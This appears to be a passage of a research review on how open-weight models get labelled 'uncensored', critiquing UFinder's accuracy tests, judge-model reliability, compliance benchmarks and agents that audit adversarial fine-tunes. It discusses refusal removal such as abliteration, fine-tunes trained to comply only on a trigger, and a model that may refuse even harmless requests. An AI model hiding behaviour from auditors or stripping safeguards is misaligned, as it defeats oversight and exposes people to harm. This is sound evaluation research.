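The four best networks performed almost equally well at labelling models. GraphSAGE, which in its common form gives all neighbours equal weight, made only one more error than GATv2, so attention hardly mattered for this task. It mattered more for datasets, where GraphSAGE was 14 points less accurate, but there were only 171 labelled datasets, so one error in a test fold changes that fold's accuracy by about three points.

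Results this similar suggest that most of the accuracy may come from the text vectors. Training an ordinary classifier on the same 4,096 numbers, without any links, would test this, but Lin and colleagues did not report doing so. If such a classifier reached 98%, the graph would add very little to the accuracy on these examples. The graph could still help with models that have uninformative cards, but most of the reference models have informative ones because the researchers selected for them.

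### How much the datasets add

Removing the dataset nodes lowered UFinder's accuracy on models from 98.85% to 98.32%, a net increase of 13 errors among 2,436 models. With this many examples, chance could move each figure by about 0.4 points in either direction, so the true gain from including datasets could be close to zero.

One would expect a small gain, since only 5.5% of the models that UFinder labelled uncensored list any dataset. If the reference examples were similar, about 67 of the 1,218 uncensored ones would list a dataset. Correcting a dozen errors among those 67 would improve accuracy for that group considerably. Lin and colleagues do not report separate accuracy for models with listed datasets, a figure that would be more useful to someone judging such a model.

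The test also understates what dataset information contributes. The researchers removed the dataset nodes but apparently left the models' text vectors unchanged, and those still reflect the dataset names. A name such as toxic-dpo-v0.1 is informative even without a separate node. The test on the 13 models therefore measures the value of knowing more about a dataset than its name.

Including the models raised accuracy on the datasets somewhat more, from 88.9% to 91.4%, a difference of about four of the 171 datasets.

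### The errors that the researchers found

Lin and colleagues describe three causes of error. One is that UFinder often treated a standard disclaimer as an admission that a model has no safeguards.

In their example, Llama-3.2-1B, the researchers probably made the mistake themselves. Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B* page attributes the training for helpfulness and safety only to "the tuned versions". It discusses refusals under the heading "Llama 3.2 Instruct", the name of the chat models. Its code example gives the model an unfinished sentence, "The key to life is", as one would with a model that only continues text.

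Meta pretrained the 1B model using the predictions of two larger Llama 3.1 models as targets. If those were chat models, the 1B model might have picked up some of their refusals. They probably weren't, because Meta usually adds "Instruct" to the names of its chat models, and the larger models' names on the card don't include it.

This error may affect more than one label. Lin and colleagues count Mistral-7B-v0.1, also a pretrained model, as uncensored, apparently because its card is clearer. If other shared cards misled the two professionals in the same way, the 1,218 examples labeled censored include more pretrained models. If UFinder learned to repeat this mistake, the test counted its wrong answers as correct.

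A second kind of error affects models and datasets with many censored relatives. The makers of code_bagel describe the dataset as uncensored, but it has more links to moderated datasets than to uncensored ones, and UFinder labelled it moderated. Inferring a label from related datasets can't easily account for someone taking moderated data and removing the refusals. The error could also spread to SpydazWeb AI, whose 47 listed datasets include code_bagel.

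The third problem is nodes with neither text nor links, which caused both false positives and false negatives. Two empty cards produce nearly the same vector, so UFinder will almost certainly give them the same label. The inputs that Lin and colleagues list don't include the repository's name, which would explain why UFinder missed OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored.

UFinder labels every node, even in cases like these. It calculates a probability for each label, so a researcher could easily have it mark a node "unknown" whenever neither label reaches, say, 90%. This would work only if the probabilities are accurate. Neural networks are often overconfident, and Lin and colleagues don't report how often UFinder is right when it gives a label a 90% probability.

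### Labels from the text that UFinder reads

The accuracy of 98.85% measures how well UFinder reproduces the reference labels, which came from text that UFinder also takes as input. The researchers labeled 866 of the uncensored examples using a tag in the model card's header. If the README text given to UFinder includes that header, UFinder would need to learn little more than to detect the tag to label those examples correctly.

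The censored labels have the same problem, because the two professionals looked for claims of safety training in the card text. As with the datasets, their high agreement is no evidence that the claims were true. UFinder's accuracy would have been the same even if every uploader in the sample had lied about their model's refusals.

A fairer test would remove the words that the labels depended on, such as "uncensored" and "RLHF", from the cards before training. UFinder would then have to use the rest of the description and the model's relatives. This test would also be much closer to UFinder's intended use. A simple search can find a model tagged "Uncensored", but a neural network could be valuable for a model like ToxicHermes, whose card doesn't mention censorship.

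### Copies in the training and test data

Copies could also have made the test too easy. About three quarters of the models that UFinder labelled uncensored are compressed versions of other models. If the same is true of the 866 tagged examples, about 645 of them are compressed copies. Several may come from the same original and so have the same parent and much the same card text.

If the labelled examples include two copies of one model, a random five-way split gives about an 80% chance that when one copy is in the test data, the other is in the training data. With three copies, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data is 96%. UFinder could then recognise the model's card from training instead of judging whether the model is uncensored.

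Lin and colleagues don't report keeping copies of a model in the same fold. Doing so would have been fairly simple, because they had already recorded which models were copies of which.

Nobody knows how much the copies raised the accuracy, and evidence from other fields suggests it could be a little or a lot. *Refnd* (2026) examined programs that predict how strongly small protein fragments act against microbes. With a random split, a simple program's predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the measured values, and a neural network's had a correlation of 0.66. Keeping similar fragments on the same side of the split lowered both to about 0.51. Most of the neural network's advantage also disappeared, so copies can distort comparisons between methods as well as scores.

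The effect was smaller in *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026), which tested programs that search source code for exposed passwords and keys. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best program scored 0.92 when the training and test data contained near-duplicates and 0.90 when they didn't. A weaker program's score fell from 0.82 to 0.77.

Copies are less of a problem if UFinder is used to label the rest of the same collection. Many of the roughly 14,700 unlabelled models are presumably copies or close relatives of labelled ones, so UFinder would have the same help there as in the test. But the test accuracy is a much weaker guide to performance on families that appeared after July 2025, when the researchers last updated their data. They could have estimated performance on new families by leaving out a whole family, such as every model descended from Mistral-7B, and testing UFinder on that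 family alone.

### Who wrote the card

The censored examples all came from official organisations, while many of the uncensored ones came from individuals. These groups write very different model cards. A company's card may have long sections on evaluation and responsible use, whereas a hobbyist's may be only a few lines long. UFinder could therefore have reached a high accuracy partly by learning to recognise how companies write.

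*When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on offshore companies. Suppose a program has to pick a company's hidden owner from a list of candidates. In the leaked data, 76% of owners had no connection in the network to the company they owned. If all the wrong candidates have a connection, the program can score almost perfectly by choosing whoever has none. The paper recommends drawing the wrong candidates from the same population as the right ones.

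For UFinder, this would mean adding models by individual uploaders that still refuse harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tunes for translation, coding or customer service may well be the largest group of language models on the Hub, but the researchers selected their censored examples in a way that excluded fine-tunes by individuals. The test therefore does not estimate how often UFinder wrongly flags these models as uncensored. Their cards are often short and do not mention safety training, so they may resemble the uncensored examples more than the censored ones.

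Some evidence suggests that UFinder didn't rely on authorship alone. It labelled as uncensored several models from Mistral AI and EleutherAI, two organisations with conventional model cards. Unless those models were among its training examples, UFinder must have used the text of their cards or their relationships to other models.

Lin and colleagues also ran 106 of the models, which is the best reply to all of these doubts. The models labelled uncensored answered harmful prompts about three times as often as those labelled censored. This result doesn't depend on the wording of any card, so the labels must contain information about behaviour. It doesn't confirm the figure of 98.85%, however, because two groups can differ greatly on average even if many individual labels are wrong.

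### From a selected pool to the whole Hub

The researchers ran UFinder on a pool in which uncensored models were common. They found 92% of the models by searching for words such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", and UFinder labelled 68% of the pool uncensored. The survey by 10a Labs had a similar pool, and GPT-5 accepted about 70% of the candidates. Uncensored models are certainly much rarer across the whole Hub, so a positive label would be less trustworthy there.

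The calculation requires two rates. Assume that UFinder finds 98.86% of uncensored models, the published recall, and wrongly flags 1.15% of censored ones, which is the overall error rate. If π is the share of models that are uncensored, the share of flagged models that really are uncensored is

precision = 0.9886π / (0.9886π + 0.0115(1 − π))

The table applies this to 100,000 models.

| Share that is uncensored | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
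|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 67,225 | 368 | 99% |
| 10% | 9,886 | 1,035 | 91% |
| 1% | 989 | 1,139 | 46% |
| 0.4% | 395 | 1,145 | 26% |

In the researchers' pool, nearly every flagged model would be uncensored. If only 1% of models were uncensored, more than half of the flags would be wrong, even with UFinder unchanged. The share in the last row is roughly the number of models that 10a Labs accepted divided by the 3 million models on the Hub.

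These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of UFinder's performance. Lin and colleagues don't say how its 28 errors were divided between the two classes. If all of them were false alarms, precision at a 1% share would be 31%, and if only four were, it would be about 75%. The false-alarm rate for ordinary hobbyist models could also be much higher or lower than 1.15%, because the test included no ordinary models from individual uploaders.

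Even with a false-alarm rate of only 1.15%, a search of 3 million models would wrongly flag more than 34,000, about three times as many as UFinder labelled uncensored in total. This is a good reason to search by keyword first, as the researchers did, even though a keyword search misses models whose uploaders avoid the usual words. Anyone using UFinder to find those models would have to test each one it flagged before calling it uncensored, which would mean running thousands of tests.

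## Testing metadata labels against behaviour

To check a label, a researcher sends the model harmful requests and counts how many it answers. This compliance rate is much better evidence than anything an uploader wrote. But it depends on the requests, the rule for scoring answers and partly on chance, so two careful testers can reach different verdicts on the same model.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

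The requests usually come from a published set that covers several kinds of harm, such as fraud, malware, violence and privacy violations. The tester stores each answer and then decides whether the model refused.

The simplest method is to search the answers for refusal phrases. It is fast and always gives the same result for the same text. But it counts unusually worded refusals and nonsense as compliance. It also counts an answer with full instructions as a refusal if the model adds a warning that contains a listed phrase.

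The alternative is to use a language model as a judge, which reads the request and the answer and applies written criteria. A good judge can recognise a refusal in any wording, but judges vary a lot in quality. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj sorted 300 answers by hand into six categories and had five models classify the same answers. The second column below measures only whether judge and human agreed that the model had complied.

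| Judge | Same category of six | Same verdict on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.3% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 71.7% | 89.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.0% | 94.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.3% | 97.3% |
| GPT-5 | 99.3% | 99.7% |

The Llama model got almost a third of the verdicts wrong, which would have moved the compliance rate by 32 percentage points if all the errors had been in the same direction. GPT-5 got nearly all of them right, although a single person's reading determined which verdicts were correct.

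Lin and colleagues used the same Llama model, with different instructions, as one of their two judges of harmfulness. For the models labelled uncensored, its scores averaged 4.18 out of 5, close to GPT-4o's 4.24. The similarity is some reassurance about the average, but the judges could still have disagreed about many individual answers.

Han and Takahashi scored answers by majority vote among three judge models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. All three agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 answers. The judges were essentially choosing between two verdicts, so picking at random would have produced full agreement 25% of the time. The measured effect of Han and Takahashi's patch for strengthening refusals also depended heavily on the scoring rule. On fine-tunes of Llama-3.2-1B, the patch raised the safety score by 8.5 points under the majority vote. On the same answers, the gain was 1.2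 points using a list of refusal phrases, and 26.6 points when one judge's vote for "refusal" was enough.

### UFinder's labels and the 106 models

Lin and colleagues checked UFinder's labels by testing 106 models, 84 labelled uncensored and 22 labelled censored. Each model received 55 requests from CatQA, a set based on the uses that companies such as OpenAI and Meta prohibit. The models labelled uncensored answered 69.3% of the requests without using any phrase from a list of refusal phrases, compared with 23.1% for those labelled censored.

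| Kind of request | Compliance, labelled uncensored | Compliance, labelled censored | GPT-4o harm score, labelled uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 89% | 30% | 4.64 |
| Political campaigning | 81% | 22% | 4.61 |
| Economic harm | 80% | 21% | 4.56 |
| Fraud and deception | 79% | 25% | 4.47 |
| Illegal activity | 77% | 24% | 4.44 |
| Privacy violations | 76% | 32% | 4.44 |
| Physical harm | 68% | 22% | 3.77 |
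| Child abuse | 66% | 21% | 3.83 |
| Hate, insults and violence | 53% | 19% | 4.47 |
| Tailored financial advice | 53% | 23% | 3.56 |
| Adult content | 40% | 15% | 3.79 |

The last column is hard to reconcile with the first. For hate, insults and violence, the phrase list counted 47% of the uncensored models' answers as refusals. If each of those had scored 1 for harm, the average over all answers could not have exceeded 3.13, but the average score GPT-4o gave was 4.47. GPT-4o may have rated many of the answers counted as refusals as harmful. If so, the compliance rates in the table are too low, especially for adult content.

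The harm scores may instead cover only the answers without a refusal phrase. In that case, the 23.1% for censored models overstates how often they gave harmful help, because the answers it counts averaged only 1.94 for harm. Either way, the true gap between the two groups is probably larger than the gap measured with the phrase list.

### Were all 84 uncensored models confirmed?

Lin and colleagues write that they randomly sampled 84 uncensored models and confirmed that all were uncensored. But they describe drawing only 48 models at random, 12 for each of the four ways of making an uncensored model, and then adding those models' parents. The other 36 uncensored models and all 22 censored ones therefore appear to be parents of the sampled 48.

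It is also unclear what a model had to do to be confirmed, because the researchers report averages for groups of models and give no cutoff with them. The 84 models could average 69.3% even if ten of them answered only 20% of the requests, as long as the other 74 averaged about 76%. A reader would need the rate for each model to apply a stricter or looser standard.

With 12 models sampled per method, compressed copies made up a quarter of the sample, but they make up about three quarters of the models that UFinder labelled uncensored. Weighting the four methods by how common they are barely changes the average, which stays at about 69%. The imbalance matters more for estimating the number of wrong labels, because even if all 12 sampled copies were uncensored, up to 22% of compressed copies, or about 1,900 models, could be mislabelled at 95% confidence.

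The test provides almost no evidence about uncensored models that UFinder missed. To estimate their number, the researchers would have had to sample from the 5,506 models that UFinder didn't label uncensored. They instead included the 22 censored models because somebody had made uncensored models from them. People mostly remove refusals from chat models whose refusals work, so these 22 probably refuse more often than a typical model labelled censored. Even a random sample of 22 with no uncensored models in it would be compatible with 13% of the 5,506, or about 700 models, being uncensored.

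The published rates for the censored group don't all fit 22 models, either. The fraud rate is 25.00%, but 22 models with five requests each would give 110 answers, and a quarter of 110 is 27.5. All eleven rates fit 28 models. The researchers may have counted a parent once for each of its sampled children, which would make the group even less varied than it looks.

### Modified and unmodified models

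Sokhansanj compared 20 modified models with five unmodified ones. DeepSeek R1 drafted 50 requests for the test, and Sokhansanj edited them by hand. Sokhansanj avoided well-known test sets because people who remove refusals may have trained their models on those sets. GPT-5 judged the answers, and partial compliance counted as compliance. Errors and nonsense, which made up about 3% of the modified models' answers, counted as refusals.

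The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Lin and colleagues found fairly similar rates, 69.3% and 23.1%, using different requests, scoring methods and ways of choosing models. The finding that models labelled uncensored comply much more often as a group is therefore quite secure.

The 80.0% figure is less certain to hold for obscure models. The selection procedure targeted the largest model in each family that could run locally, with a preference for recent releases, so small fine-tunes by inexperienced uploaders had little chance of inclusion. Those uploaders are the most likely to have uncensored a model badly.

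The unmodified models included DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the fine-tune that complied with 39% of the requests. The other four averaged about 14%. A classifier that looked for deliberate removal of refusals would have good reason to label the DeepSeek model censored. A tester would label it uncensored with a cutoff of 25% compliance, but censored with a cutoff of 50%.

The model did have some refusals left to remove. A version that another uploader had uncensored complied more often than the original, though it still ranked in the lower half of the 20 modified models.

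### One rate for many kinds of request

A single compliance rate can hide large differences between kinds of request. In Sokhansanj's test, the unmodified models complied with almost none of the direct requests for harmful instructions, and the modified ones with more than 75%. Compliance rose least for requests for biased or stereotyped content, so a model can be uncensored about fraud and still decline to write a racist text. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals may care less about these requests.

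More than a quarter of the 50 requests concern Chinese regulations, including rules on political speech, so some of them test something other than ordinary safety. A Western company's model that answers such a request was usually never trained to refuse it. A model that declines may be censored only on political topics. The Chinese rules may partly explain why unmodified models complied relatively often with requests in Sokhansanj's category of social harm.

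The choice of requests can decide the label. The modified DeepSeek models complied with 50% of the general requests, 74% of those about Chinese rules and 80% of those about EU rules. With a cutoff of 60%, the group would be labelled censored on the first set and uncensored on the other two. The mix of CatQA categories likewise affects Lin and colleagues' total, in which tailored financial advice counts as much as malware. For someone worried about cybercrime, the malware and fraud rates matter much more than the overall figure.

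### Safety notes compared with test results

Han and Takahashi tested whether models whose cards mention safety are actually safer. They took 12 derivatives of two small chat models and listed the safety note, if any, on each card. They then gave every model five sets of harmful requests and jailbreaks and scored it from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The table shows how each score differed from that of the official chat model in the same family.

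| Model | Safety note on the card | Difference in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | |
| Llama-3.2-1B, pretrained | Yes, Meta's default | −17.5 |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Yes, content safety | −14.2 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | No | −5.7 |
| code-instruct | No | −3.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Yes, human oversight | −2.0 |
| Abliterated | Yes, refusal removal | −1.9 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Yes, documented safety | −1.1 |
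| Vikhr-Instruct | No | +6.2 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | |
| Sushi-Coder | No | −13.5 |
| hh_harmful | No | −2.7 |
| DynaGuard-1.7B | Yes, safety datasets | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Yes, refusal penalties | +18.5 |

The seven models with a note scored 2.5 points below their chat models on average, and the five without one scored 3.7 points below. Llama derivatives with a note did worse than those without (−7.3 against −0.8), but Qwen derivatives with a note did much better (+9.5 against −8.1). Han and Takahashi conclude that safety notes are "a poor prior", meaning a poor starting guess about behaviour.

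Lineage helps to explain why the Aegis model had one of the worst results, scoring almost as low as the pretrained model, even though its maker used and documented a safety dataset. In the layer that the researchers compared, its weights differ from the chat model's by 18.3%, exactly as much as the pretrained model's do. The maker therefore probably started from the pretrained model, which would mean that Aegis never had Meta's refusal training and that its own safety training didn't make up for that. But the code-instruct model's weights also differ by 18.3%, and it lost only 3.1 points, so its parent alone would have been a poor guide to its score.

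The abliterated model's score fell by only 1.9 points, which is surprising because abliteration is an edit meant to suppress refusals. The edit may have failed, or the test may have hidden its effect. Han and Takahashi gave every model a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request) telling it to refuse unsafe requests. The official chat model scored only 55.8 with this prompt, and the judges disagreed so often that a difference of a few points means very little.

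Qwen3-1.7B-FC's safety score rose by 18.5 points, but its score for accepting harmless requests fell by 29.7 points. Some of its apparent safety may therefore be a tendency to refuse requests of any kind. A test should include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because harmful requests alone can't distinguish such a model from one that refuses selectively.

The researchers chose these 12 models by hand from cards with relatively good documentation, so the results can't be used to estimate how often undocumented models on the Hub are unsafe. The results do agree with earlier work on toxic language. *The Effect of Fine-Tuning on Language Model Toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) found that community fine-tunes can differ from their parents in ways that are hard to predict.

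### How much a score changes between tests

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much safety scores change when a researcher varies details that should not matter. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on the Dolly and Alpaca datasets. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which control the chance elements of training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They added 50 checkpoints of the Llama model trained on its own answers, for a total of 150. They tested each checkpoint on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 kinds of harm.

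The random seed alone could change compliance considerably. After four passes through Dolly, one version of the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests and another with 82%. The two had the same parent, data and settings, so their model cards could have been identical.

That comparison used a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. The fine-tuned Llama models complied more often on average at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped, so a team that had trained only one model could have found the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear effect of temperature.

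Repeated tests of the same unchanged model gave different results at a temperature of 0.7, and results generally varied more after fine-tuning. For example, one model scolded the user for a hateful request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

The dataset had a larger effect than these random variations. Fine-tuning raised compliance far less when the Llama model's own answers replaced those in Dolly and Alpaca and the questions stayed the same. The mechanics of fine-tuning were the same in both cases, so they were evidently not the main cause of the increase.

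That increase is harder to interpret because the paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned but links to the pretrained versions. If the researchers used those, the models had little refusal training to lose, and part of the increase came from their learning to answer questions at all. The differences between seeds and between repeated runs would still be real.

Compliance also doesn't measure how harmful an answer is. Two of the fine-tuned models fulfilled the same request for insults, and SORRY-Bench's judge counted both answers as compliant. On a separate 0-to-1 scale for toxic language, one answer scored 0.04 and the other 0.90.

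The number of requests is another source of error. If a model would comply with a share p of all requests of a certain kind, and the tester draws n of them at random, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

and the margin at 95% confidence is about twice that. For a rate of 39%, the margin is about 14 points with 50 requests and 5 points with 440. The DeepSeek distillation's result is therefore clearly different from 80%, but not from 30% or 50%. With only five requests for each kind of harm, as in Lin and colleagues' test, the margin for one model is over 40 points. Their rates by kind of harm are useful for groups of models but nearly worthless for any single one.

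### Agents that read the data and question the model

A fixed list of requests can also fail if someone has trained the model to hide its behaviour. Such a model may refuse every ordinary harmful request and comply only when the request contains a certain trigger or is written in a code. To detect this, a tester needs some idea of which triggers or codes to try, and the training data may provide it.

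Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to audit fine-tuned models. The agent could read the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a standard test of 330 harmful requests, and adapt that test to anything suspicious in the data. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10. They tested the agent on eight fine-tunes made with known attack methods and five harmless ones, auditing each one 20 times.

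The table shows how often the agent detected the attack when it audited adversarial fine-tunes, at two false-alarm rates on harmless fine-tunes.

| What the agent could use | Detected with no false alarms | Detected with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% |
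| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% |
| All tools, including summaries of the data and running code | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, reviewed by another agent | 49.4% | 50.7% |

Reading the data helped mainly because it let the agent design a better test. The standard test alone detected fewer than one in five attacks at the 1% rate, while a test adapted to the data helped detect nearly half. This supports using metadata and behaviour tests together, even when the metadata is not enough to assign a label.

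The false-alarm rates are rough because they come from only 100 audits of harmless fine-tunes per set of tools, covering just five models. A rate of 1% therefore means a single false alarm. With all tools, allowing no false alarms lowers detection from 56.2% to 6.2%. The version with ten audits looks more dependable because its detection rate hardly depends on the exact false-alarm limit.

The agent often gave harmless fine-tunes high risk scores, sometimes with good reason, because ordinary training can weaken refusals. Egler and colleagues also point out that a strong enough auditor can jailbreak a model that nobody has tampered with, which makes it hard to say what counts as a false alarm.

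Like UFinder's labels, the agent's warnings would be less reliable where adversarial models are rare. If 10 of 1,000 fine-tunes were adversarial, only about 36% of its warnings would be correct, even if the agent had all its tools and a 1% false-alarm rate.

It is also uncertain how well the method would work on Hugging Face. The researchers tested GPT models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, where the company has both the training data and the original model. On Hugging Face, either may be missing. A model openly advertised as uncensored doesn't need such an elaborate audit, since its maker has no reason to hide its behaviour and a plain list of requests should be enough. Auditing agents seem most useful for a popular model that has public training data and is claimed to be safe. The main agent here ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and current models would probably do better.

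### A label that records its evidence

None of these studies establishes a standard way to combine records with tests. Their results suggest that a researcher should keep the kinds of evidence separate, because the label "uncensored" alone doesn't show whether it is based on one word in a title or on hundreds of test requests. The following scheme combines lessons from these studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

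| Basis of the label | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Declared | The uploader's claim and where it appears | OrpoLlama-3-8B-instruct-uncensored, where the only evidence is the name |
| Inferred from data | The datasets and, if known, how the uploader used them | ToxicHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, trained to prefer the harmful answers in toxic-dpo-v0.1 |
| Inferred from lineage | The parent, the parent's own label and the type of relation | An 8-bit copy of an uncensored model |
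| Tested | Compliance by kind of request, with the test conditions | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which complied with 39% in Sokhansanj's test |
| Unknown | Which parts of the record the researcher checked | A fine-tune with an empty card and no recorded parent |

A researcher can record several entries for one model. For ToxicHermes, these could be its training dataset, its uncensored parent model and a test in which 93% of its answers contained no refusal phrase. All three suggest that the model is uncensored, so there is little reason to spend more time on it.

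If the label and the test result disagree, the researcher should record both. The maker of the abliterated Llama-3.2-1B model calls it uncensored, but it scored almost the same as the official chat model when both had instructions to refuse. Someone who recorded only the test result would lose a good reason to repeat the test without those instructions. A test result should normally outweigh a label, but only for the kinds of request and the conditions that the test covered.

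"Unknown" should stay separate from "censored" in any count. "Unknown" can also be the right label after a test, for instance if the margin of error around a model's compliance rate includes the cutoff.

### Choosing which models to test

A researcher with a limited budget should first group quantised copies with their original models. One test of an original can then provide evidence for the labels on many repositories, but copies in formats known to damage refusals need separate tests.

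Widely used models should be tested next, because a wrong label on one of them affects the most people. Of the 11,598 models that UFinder labelled uncensored, about 8% had more than 10,000 downloads, and 25 had more than a million. At ten minutes per installation, one machine could install the roughly 900 models with more than 10,000 downloads in just over six days. Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, so checking which models applications rely on also helps. Lin and colleagues found 98 open-weight uncensored models in 52 web applications, 18 of which used MythoMax-L2-13b.

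After that, tests are most informative where the evidence conflicts, such as for a model with a toxic dataset and a claim of safety training, or a merge of censored and uncensored parents. A test can change the label in these cases, but it will usually just confirm the label of a model with "abliterated" in its name and an abliterated parent.

Many model cards don't indicate whether the model is uncensored, and there are too many such models to test individually. Testing a random sample is enough to estimate how many comply with harmful requests, although models outside the sample remain labelled "unknown". Researchers should draw this sample even if most of the testing budget goes to popular models.

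A short test of 50 requests can easily distinguish a true rate of 20% from one of 80%, because the margin of error at either rate is about 11 points. The researcher can then give models with intermediate results several hundred requests, repeated at the temperature people are likely to use. The researcher should choose the cutoff before seeing the results and check a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand.

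The record of each test should include the request set, the judge, the system prompt, the temperature, the number of runs and the date. It should also identify the exact file and version, because an uploader can replace the weights in a repository without changing its name.
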